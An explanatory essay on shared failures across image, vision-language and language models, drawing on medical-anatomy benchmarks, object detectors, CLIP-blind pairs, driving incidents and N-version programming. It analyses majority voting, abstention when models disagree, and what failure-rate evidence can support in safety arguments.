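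The test photographs should be a random sample, not filtered by any tested model's errors, and people should check the labels. To study harder images, researchers could select them with models that they then leave out of the comparison. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) did something similar by dividing 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves with similar accuracies and using one half to find the hardest way to match eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background.

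Li then tested the other half on objects and backgrounds from new photographs, pasted together. The new photographs mattered because the hardest of 40,320 possible matchings is bound to look harder than it really is on the photographs used to find it. To rule out errors caused by the pasting, Li counted only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back into their own photographs. Their average accuracy was 43.7% on the hard matches and 50.3% on random matches of the same objects and backgrounds.

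Pictures of aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea produced most of the drop. All 40 models were ImageNet classifiers, so they could have failed together because of what they learned from ImageNet, or because such pictures are hard for any model. Li's design could distinguish these possibilities if half the models had learned from photographs in which aeroplanes often appear in front of buildings.

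## Whether shared failures appear in medicine, object detection and driving

Giving each photograph a single label encourages an ImageNet classifier to rely on the background as well as the object. If single labels cause most shared failures, such failures should be less common among models that mark each object separately or answer questions in words. Li and colleagues found some support for this, since object detectors did better on ImageNet-A than classifiers built on the same networks.

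The other possibility is that models fail on the same images when a real scene differs from what was typical in their training data. The failures should then recur across quite different tasks, and the wrong answers should tend to be ones that are usually correct. For example, most models would answer "five" if asked how many fingers are on a six-fingered hand.

### Rare anatomy

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested this with 200 real medical images, 100 of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs. They asked the same 34 simple questions about both groups, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The unusual conditions are all rare. For example, about one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, where the two kidneys are fused into one, and about one in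 10,000 has organs arranged in mirror image.

The team chose the images by their anatomy and not by whether a model got them wrong, so adversarial filtration can't explain the results. They tested 25 vision-language models from nine organisations. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little experience of radiology answered the same questions. These are the students' results and those of eight of the models:

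| | Accuracy, typical | Accuracy, atypical | Atypical images given the typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4 | 71.8% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78.0% | 25.9% | 66.2% |
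| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 25 models on typical anatomy but was below average on atypical anatomy. A program that ignored the image and always gave the typical answer would score 100% on typical images and 0% on atypical ones, so a high score on typical images isn't good evidence that a model is using the image.

When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. They answered "five" in 74% of cases for people with extra fingers or toes, and "two" in 96% of cases for people with a single fused kidney. Two models picked at random would therefore both answer "two" for the fused kidney at least about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96). This is strong evidence that the models share the same wrong answers, but it comes from very few images, only about three atypical ones per question.

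Mayer and colleagues don't report how often pairs of models failed on the same image across the whole set. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a rough estimate of the agreement that rarity alone would cause. If θ were 0.29 for every typical image and 0.72 for every atypical one, the average κ between two models would be about 0.18, even if their errors were unrelated within each group. The true figure is probably higher, since the models failed much more often on some conditions than on others. GPT-5, for example, got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions.

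MedGemma 4B has the same architecture as the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B but was also trained on medical material. It was 26 points more accurate than Gemma on typical anatomy and 4 points less accurate on atypical anatomy. The extra training seems to have taught it what bodies usually look like without making it better at noticing exceptions.

### How an expectation can override the image

A model combines what it can make out in an image with how likely each answer was in its training. Suppose, with an invented figure for the evidence, that a scan favours one fused kidney over two separate kidneys by 100 to 1. If one person in 500 has a fused kidney, the odds are

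one : two = (1 / 499) × (100 / 1) ≈ 0.2

So "two" is still about 5 times as likely as "one". Any model that has learned the true frequency will make the same mistake if it extracts evidence weaker than 499 to 1 from the scan. If it extracted evidence of 10,000 to 1, "one" would be about 20 times as likely as "two". The students presumably also expected two kidneys, but they got more evidence from the image.

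This kind of error can go unnoticed for a long time. Among ordinary patients, a model that always answered "two kidneys" would miss a horseshoe kidney in only one of every 500 cases. Rare conditions still matter in medicine, because a surgeon may plan an operation around them.

Mayer and colleagues tested the role of expectation by telling three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy. They also gave the models the atypical answer and told them to answer differently only if the image showed direct evidence for another. This hint was correct for atypical images, so it isn't surprising that GPT-5's accuracy on them rose from 44% to 95%. It was wrong for typical images, where accuracy fell from 80% to 42% for GPT-5, from 81% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 67% to 57% for Llama 4 Maverick. A few words of text could therefore outweigh a clear image, at least for GPT-5 and Gemini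 2.5 Pro.

On treatment questions, the same three models had a different default and tended to choose the more cautious option. For 70 of the images, the team asked them to choose between two clinical decisions, such as a routine scan or a referral for genetic counselling. The cautious option was correct for atypical anatomy, and GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of atypical images but only 22.9% of typical ones. Models that share this tendency can therefore fail together on healthy patients. GPT-5's overall accuracy was about 56%, compared with 50% for always choosing the cautious option.

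Bravo, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Look but Don't See*, found a related effect in images from inside the digestive tract. When questions used anatomical names, GPT-4o was right on 68% of the original images and on 46% after the researchers rotated them. When the questions referred only to markers drawn on the image, accuracy reached 87%. Naming the organ seems to make the model answer based on where organs usually are. The drop after rotation shows how much the models relied on the usual layout, although the rotated images aren't natural adversarial examples.

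### Prompting, reasoning and size

Mayer and colleagues warned eight models that an image might contain rare or non-standard anatomy. Accuracy on atypical images rose by 4 to 14 points for seven of them and fell by 6 for GLM-4.5V. All eight still did worse on atypical anatomy than on typical anatomy, so expectation may not be the whole problem. They also tried nine other prompts on three models, including one that asked the models to reason in German in case their expectations were tied to English. None of these prompts closed the gap, nor did showing a model one typical and one atypical example with the correct answers.

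Longer reasoning changed accuracy on atypical images by only 1 to 4 points for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size made little difference in the Qwen3-VL family, where the smallest model scored 25.0% and one with more than a hundred times as many parameters scored 25.9%. Models could answer "unsure" but did so for only 2.5% of atypical images.

Mayer and colleagues also asked two models to draw a box around every structure they were supposed to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on only 9.9% of atypical images, compared with 83.7% of typical ones. Qwen3-VL 235B drew the right number on 18.0% of atypical images. This suggests that the problem starts before the model puts its answer into words, although a bias toward the usual two kidneys could also lead a model to draw two boxes.

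It is less clear whether the models' vision components capture the unusual anatomy. The team used two models to convert each image into a set of numbers, then compared the distances between images. For nine of the ten most common questions, the closest pair of a typical and an atypical image was closer than the median pair of typical images. But this is weak evidence about whether the components capture the anatomy, because the closest of many pairs will usually be closer than the median pair even when the two groups are fairly distinct.

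All the general-purpose models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *CDH-Bench* (2026), which asks about scenes that contradict common sense, found large differences between two more recent models. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% when common sense gave the right answer and 63.7% when it didn't, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and 90.3%. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell when the scene contradicted common sense, by about 7 points for Gemini and about 36 for GPT-5.4. So a strong model doesn't have to answer from expectation instead of the image this often, and models that share an expectation won't necessarily fail on the same images.

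### Photographs that fool object detectors

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked for ordinary photographs that fool object detectors trained on MSCOCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs labelled with 80 kinds of common object.

Lau and colleagues used a detector called EfficientDet-D7 to filter photographs from OpenImages, which has about 1.9 million. They kept a photograph if the detector made at least one error with more than 80% confidence. An error was either a wrong label on a correctly located object or a box that matched no labelled object. Two boxes matched only if their overlap was more than half of the area they covered together.

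This left 43,860 photographs. Five people then checked each one and voted on whether the original label was right and the object easy to identify. They rejected objects that were blurred, partly hidden or only drawings, which left 7,934 photographs. There is no separate human score, but the vote removed anything that most of the checkers couldn't identify.

About one in 240 of the OpenImages photographs both produced a confident error and passed the human check, which gives a rough idea of how common such photographs are. This rate is a low estimate of how often the detector was wrong, because it leaves out less confident errors and objects the detector missed.

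The team tested seven detectors using mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and lowers its score for wrong boxes. The scale runs from 0 to 100:

| Detector | MSCOCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | The same, ignoring unlisted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 (slightly different MSCOCO test) | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
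| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7, the filter model | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

All seven detectors scored between 10 and about 15 on the new photographs, although their MSCOCO scores were very different. EfficientDet-D7, the model used to filter the photographs, did about as well as the others. The filter required only one confident error per photograph, so EfficientDet-D7 could still get other objects right, whereas ImageNet-A kept only images that ResNet-50 got wrong.

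Many of the errors involve objects outside the 80 classes. The filter model labelled a shark as an aeroplane and a coin as a clock. It had no correct label for either, though it could have left them unlabelled. The last column of the table excludes these errors. There, EfficientDet-D7 still scores only half as much as it does on MSCOCO, but Faster R-CNN scores slightly more than it does on MSCOCO. The failures on familiar objects therefore didn't transfer clearly to every detector. The comparison is rough, because the new photographs have about one listed object each, while MSCOCO's have about seven.

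Lau and colleagues also examined possible causes. When they cut out the main object and pasted it onto six new backgrounds, such as a beach or a forest, the detector's confidence hardly changed. When they swapped patches inside the bounding box until the shape was barely recognisable, confidence fell only modestly, and the detector still labelled a shark as an aeroplane. So the detectors seem to rely on local texture and parts, and to ignore the surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that classifiers rely too much on backgrounds. In the shark image, using the background would have helped the detector, because aeroplanes are rarely under water.

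Gaps in the training photographs are a likely reason for the shared failures. MSCOCO has few underwater scenes because its makers searched for photographs by class and it has no class for fish. Lau and colleagues mapped the photographs by visual similarity and found that many of the adversarial ones fell in regions where MSCOCO has few pictures. All seven detectors learned from MSCOCO, so their training data had the same gaps. However, each test of the causes used only one detector, so the other six may not fail for the same reasons.

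### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

Many vision-language models use a pretrained network, often a version of CLIP, to turn a picture into numbers for the language model. If CLIP gives two different pictures almost the same numbers, every model built on it may struggle to tell them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such pairs and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

The search compared photographs from ImageNet and a large web collection using two networks, CLIP and DINOv2, the second of which learned from pictures without captions. Each network represents a photograph as a list of numbers. The similarity of two photographs is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote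 a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options would earn 25%. Of the models tested in late 2023 and early 2024, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. A model can score below 25% by giving the same answer to both pictures, because one of those answers must be wrong.

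A plausible common cause here is the shared vision network. Researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as counting, direction and viewpoint, and compared CLIP's accuracy on each kind with that of the full models. The correlation was above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-type vision networks. However, the correlation is imprecise because it rests on only nine kinds of question, and some kinds may be hard for any model, which could also produce a correlation.

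Replacing CLIP with a larger relative helped only partly. The researchers tested ten CLIP-type networks on a simpler task, matching pictures to descriptions. The CLIP model that had selected the pairs scored 19.3%, and the best of the others, trained on a different set of web pictures, scored 39.3%. Seven of the nine kinds of question remained hard for all ten. So the weakness isn't specific to one network, although using CLIP to select the pairs probably exaggerates it for closely related networks. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) raised a CLIP model's score from 18.5% to 30.4% by training it on edited pictures and longer captions.

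Complete vision-language models have improved much more. Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 86.33% on MMVP. That is 259 out of 300, so the score probably counts single questions. If so, GPT-5 got both questions right in 109 to 129 of the 150 pairs, or 73% to 86%. People still score higher, but the gap is far smaller than it was for GPT-4V.

### NaturalBench

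*NaturalBench* (2024) also uses pairs of photographs, but it selects captioned ones where CLIP-type models or a model called BLIP-2 matched one picture with the other's caption. ChatGPT wrote questions with different answers for the two pictures, and the researchers kept a question only if two people independently agreed on both answers. The English part has 7,600 picture-question combinations.

Each test item has two pictures and two questions, and the strictest score gives credit only if all four answers are right. Guessing earns 6.3%. Fifty-five models took the test:

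| | Single answers right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 14.8% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2% | 2.1% |

The models look worse on the strict score, which requires all four answers to be right, than on single answers. If o3 had an independent 86.1% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all four right 55% of the time, which is almost exactly its actual strict score. It trails people by 37 points on the strict score but only 11 on single answers. BLIP-2 had the lowest score, perhaps partly because the researchers used it to choose the photographs.

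The older models often gave the same answer whatever the picture showed, and many favoured "yes". LLaVA-1.5 answered a question correctly for both pictures 39.6% of the time, below the 47% that its accuracy on single answers would predict if the two answers were independent. For o3, the figures were 73.4% and 74%, so either this tendency had nearly disappeared or something else had offset it.

*NaturalBench* also tested models that were forced to give different answers for the two pictures. GPT-4o then got both right 94.0% of the time, up from 65.0%. Part of this gain is automatic, because the same constraint would raise a random guesser from 25% to 50%. The rest suggests that GPT-4o had often detected the difference between the pictures but was biased enough toward one answer to give it for both. This resembles the anatomy results, except that the expectation concerns the answer "yes" rather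 than the human body.

*MVI-Bench* (2025) compares models' accuracy on normal and misleading pictures in six categories. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 were all less accurate on the misleading pictures in every category. In one category, their scores fell from 80–91% to 54–58%. The similar drops suggest that the same kinds of picture are hard for both OpenAI's and Google's models, but the models could be wrong on different pictures within the category.

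Newer models still share weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% on questions about things like colours and actions but 27.5% on counting. None of the eight models compared scored higher on counting. These scores don't show whether the models miscounted the same pictures.

### Road scenes without an attacker

Unusual road scenes usually become known when a car mishandles one, so most reports concern a single maker's system. In May 2016, a Tesla using the driver-assistance system Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot wasn't designed to identify traffic crossing the car's path, so the white side against the sky was at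 most part of the cause.

Low sun is a more direct example of a natural scene that can make a camera fail. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in which glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Glare can blind people too, so these scenes count as natural adversarial examples only if a human driver could have seen what was ahead.

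In a video from 2021, a Tesla's screen showed a stream of traffic lights while the car followed a truck that was carrying unlit ones. The system correctly recognised the traffic lights but not that they were cargo. The detectors that Lau and colleagues examined seem to ignore an object's surroundings, which would make them prone to this mistake.

Two cars failing on the same scene may not show that independently trained models share failures. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software predicted its path wrongly. Both cars ran the same software, so they count as one model here. The error was also in predicting movement, which is a different task from recognising an object.

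To find out whether several makers' systems share a failure, investigators would need to run recordings of the scene through each system. That is harder than showing one photograph to several classifiers, because the cars have different cameras and sensors. Lau and colleagues compared seven separately trained detectors, and their photographs include a van labelled as a truck and a car labelled as a motorcycle. But those detectors weren't built for driving, and it is unclear how many of them made either mistake, because the scores cover the whole collection.

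## What shared failures do to a system that relies on several models

Engineers run several models on the same input because models whose errors are independent rarely fail together. Shared failures reduce this benefit, and a vote among the models can be less accurate than the best single model.

### Three models and a vote

Suppose three models classify an image and the system takes the majority answer. If each has probability θ of misclassifying that image, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3θ²(1 − θ), and the chance that all three are wrong is θ³. Together these give

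P(at least two wrong) = 3θ² − 2θ³

If θ were 0.1 for every image, the vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time (0.03 − 0.002). In the earlier example, each model is also wrong on 10% of images, but θ is 0.02 for 90% of the images and 0.82 for the other 10%:

| Images | Share of all images | One model wrong | Vote wrong | Contribution to the vote's overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.11% |
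| Hard | 10% | 82% | 91.4% | 9.14% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 9.25% | 9.25% |

A majority vote corrects nearly all the errors on easy images, but a single model makes few errors on those anyway. On hard images, the vote does worse than a single model because the occasional correct answer is outvoted. Voting helps only on images where θ, the chance that a model is wrong, is below 0.5.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem:

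| Models voting | Vote wrong, if errors were independent | Vote wrong, two levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.25% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 9.57% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 9.88% |

These figures count the vote as wrong whenever most of the models are wrong. If the wrong models choose different labels, there may be no majority label, and the system could detect that something is wrong.

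### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which consisted of a million more.

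Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot about 180 degrees. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry and not to the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

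Knight and Leveson's failure counts also show how well a vote among three of the programs would have worked:

| System | Average failures in a million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs voting | about 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |

So voting helped a great deal, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

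Voting worked much better here than in the image example because the correct programs were always in the majority. At most eight of the 27 programs failed any one test. But nearly every model misclassifies the photographs that Meding and colleagues call impossible.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification, and 48 programs passed the 200 tests. In the main experiment, two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

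The 2026 experiment had a smaller excess of joint failures than the 1986 one, but voting reduced failures by a factor of only three, compared with about 19 for the students' programs in 1986. The difference comes from how many programs failed at once. On tests where at least two programs failed, the average group of three gave a wrong answer about 31% of the time in 2026 and 3% in 1986. How often at least two programs fail together is therefore not enough to predict how well voting will work.

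### When different methods help

If everyone finds the same inputs hard, one response is to build the versions in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and Miller analysed this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to two development methods, A and B, which gives the covariance formula used earlier for models trained in two ways. In the example there, where each kind of model is 90% accurate and has its own hardest tenth of the images, joint failures depend on the overlap as follows:

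| Overlap between the two hardest tenths | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.76% |
| Half | 3.56% |
| None | 0.36% |
| (Independent errors) | 1% |

With no overlap, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real system, but diversity can help even if the covariance is positive, because joint failures become rarer as the overlap shrinks.

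A pair of models built by different methods can have a higher expected rate of joint failure than the better of the two pairs that use a single method twice, though not higher than both. This can happen if method B is much less reliable than method A, because B's models may then fail on most of A's hard images as well as on many others.

In a three-way majority vote, different models can make more errors than copies of a single model, even if all the models are equally accurate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, model A misclassifies images 1 to 100, model B misclassifies 1 to 50 and 101 to 150, and model C misclassifies 51 to 150. Each model is 90% accurate, and no image fools all three. But each of the first 150 images fools two of them, so the vote is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 10% for three copies of model A.

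### Combining vision models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues showed experimentally in 2021 that such gains are possible with photographs. When two models disagree, neither has a majority, so their combination tended to follow the more confident one. This works if each model is more confident than the other on the images that only it gets right. This pattern was clear for CLIP and ResNet-50 but hardly present for two runs of ResNet-50.

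A weaker model could improve a stronger one, though sometimes only slightly:

| Stronger model | Weaker model added | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, 85.1% | SE-ResNeXt-26d, 77.6% | 85.7% |
| ALIGN, adapted to ImageNet, 84.7% | Inception-v3, 77.9% | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3, 80.9% | ALIGN, not adapted, 75.5% | 84.9% |
| BiT, 82.9% | ALIGN, not adapted, 75.5% | 83.2% |

These gains are probably a little generous, because the researchers chose each partner by how well the combination scored.

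Newer vision-language models gain less from voting. Bugaud had 17 of them vote on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The vote scored 86.70%, only 0.4 points above the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.9% of the questions. The vote gained about 2.2 points on questions where the best model was wrong and some other model was right, but lost about 2 points on questions where the majority overruled the best model. On GQA, another set of such questions, the vote scored slightly below the best model (64.02% against 64.25%).

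Counting votes by family helped somewhat. When Bugaud combined the votes within each family and then gave the better families more weight, accuracy on VQAv2 rose to 87.19%. The same method lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on questions about text in pictures, where one large family was particularly good. A program trained to choose among the models' answers raised GQA accuracy to 66.47%, but training it required questions with known answers.

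A single model can also have diversity built in, as some vision-language models do by using several vision networks, or encoders. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) switched off one or more encoders at a time. Eagle-X5 7B lost less than 4% of its performance with a particular three of its five encoders switched off. Cambrian-1 8B performed 3.5% better with the best three of its encoders than with all four.

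In another Eagle model, switching off one encoder cut performance on text and charts by 93%, so the other encoders provided almost no backup on those tasks. The experiment shows how much the full model depends on each encoder, but not whether separate models built on those encoders would make the same errors.

Shared failures can also cause harm when the models belong to different organisations and their outputs are never combined. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, give the example of patients at several hospitals receiving wrong doses at the same time because the hospitals' dosage models were all trained on similar public data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, they trained several kinds of small image classifier on the same photographs. Errors were strongly correlated between two convolutional networks but only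 weakly between those networks and other kinds of model. The estimates are rough because they used 500 test images per dataset.

### Votes among language models

Studies of language models have tested far more models than most vision studies have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

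Better models make fewer errors, so they don't necessarily fail together more often overall, but the errors they still make are more alike. Some of these errors may come from faulty answer keys.

Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen:

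| Test | Vote of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli calculates that the nine models were worth about two independent votes, and that differences in difficulty explain 7% of the vote's shortfall on MNLI. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. But an item can be easy for people and hard for most models, as ImageNet-A shows, so θ could explain much more of the shortfall.

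In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, partly because models with less than 60% accuracy counted as much as the best one. That can't be the whole reason, because 15 independent models with the same accuracies would have reached about 98% by voting. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

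Choosing models from different companies may also help less than their error correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two language models both accept a false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading verdicts, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation but jointly accepted slightly more false claims (8.9% against 8.4%). How often two models err together depends on their accuracy as well as their error correlation, so adding a less accurate model from another family can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

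### Different sensors and different inputs

A second sensor can provide information that the first lacks. Glare that hides a pedestrian from two cameras may not hide the pedestrian from a radar. Aircraft similarly estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles.

However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that different sensors don't guarantee independent failures, because the software that interprets their signals may share design faults. If the camera and radar models were both trained on data with few people crossing motorways, both may misclassify a real pedestrian there as noise. Sensors can also share physical weaknesses. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

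Giving the same program a slightly different input takes less work. When researchers tried this with the programs from the 1986 experiment, the chance that a program would fail again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The equivalent for a classifier is another crop or a closer view, which mainly helps with small objects.

### Abstaining when models disagree

A system can also treat disagreement as a warning and either hand the decision to a person or fall back on a safe default. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals, and the signals turned red if the results differed. But a car in fast traffic may not have a safe default.

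A system that relies on several models fails if the models agree on a wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two cases in which every model is wrong. If the models give different wrong answers, their disagreement reveals the failure, but if they give the same wrong answer, nobody notices.

In the two-difficulty example, suppose a system answers only when three models agree. All three are wrong on 5.5% of images and all three are right on 84.8%. If the wrong models always choose the same label, the system abstains on about 10% of images and is wrong on 6.1% of those it answers. If they never all choose the same label, it abstains on 15% and makes no errors. The system's abstention and error rates therefore depend heavily on whether the models give the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure.

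Kohli's results on MNLI fall between these extremes. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them. Answering only those 319 items would have reduced the error rate from 28% to 9% but left 68% of the items unanswered. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these they disagreed about the wrong answer, so the system would have abstained. On the other 29 they all gave the same wrong answer.

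### What a safety argument can claim

Suppose a manufacturer knows only that one model is wrong on 10% of images and another on 5%. Gorbett and colleagues use these figures to illustrate a standard result about two error rates, p1 and p2:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p1, p2)

If one model fails on 5% of images and the other on 10%, they could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 5% of images. The joint rate would be 0.5% if the failures were independent, but the separate error rates are no evidence of independence. From these rates alone, the manufacturer can justifiably claim only that joint failures are no more common than the better model's errors.

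If three models are each wrong on 10% of images, their majority vote can be wrong on as many as 15%, as in the example with models A, B and C. The three accuracy figures alone therefore can't show that the vote is more accurate than a single member.

To claim more, the manufacturer has to run the models on the same labelled images and count how often they fail together. If the images represent those the system will process in use, the chance of seeing no joint failures in *n* images is (1 − q)^n, where *q* is the true rate of joint failure. For *q* = 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 1% after about 4,600 images, so a test of that size with no joint failures would support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

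Supporting a claim of 1 failure in a million would take about 4.6 million images. Showing that each of two models fails no more than once in 1,000 images and multiplying the rates would take fewer, but it assumes the models fail independently, which is what the test needs to establish. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can't establish independence at extremely low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

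ImageNet-A is unsuitable for such a test because its images don't represent those a system would normally receive. The labels also need careful checking, since wrong labels can create apparent joint failures or hide real ones.

The measurement applies only to the combination of models that the manufacturer tested. Littlewood and colleagues stress that averages over many possible combinations are weak evidence about any particular one. They also recommend treating a program as new after each fix, because the fix may have introduced a fault. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer needs to measure joint failure again after retraining one of the models.

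An overall rate can also hide a dangerous condition. If one in 2,000 of a system's images shows dense fog and both of its models always fail on those images, fog adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate of joint failure. The manufacturer would need enough images of fog, and of any other condition in which the models are likely to fail together, to report a separate rate for each.
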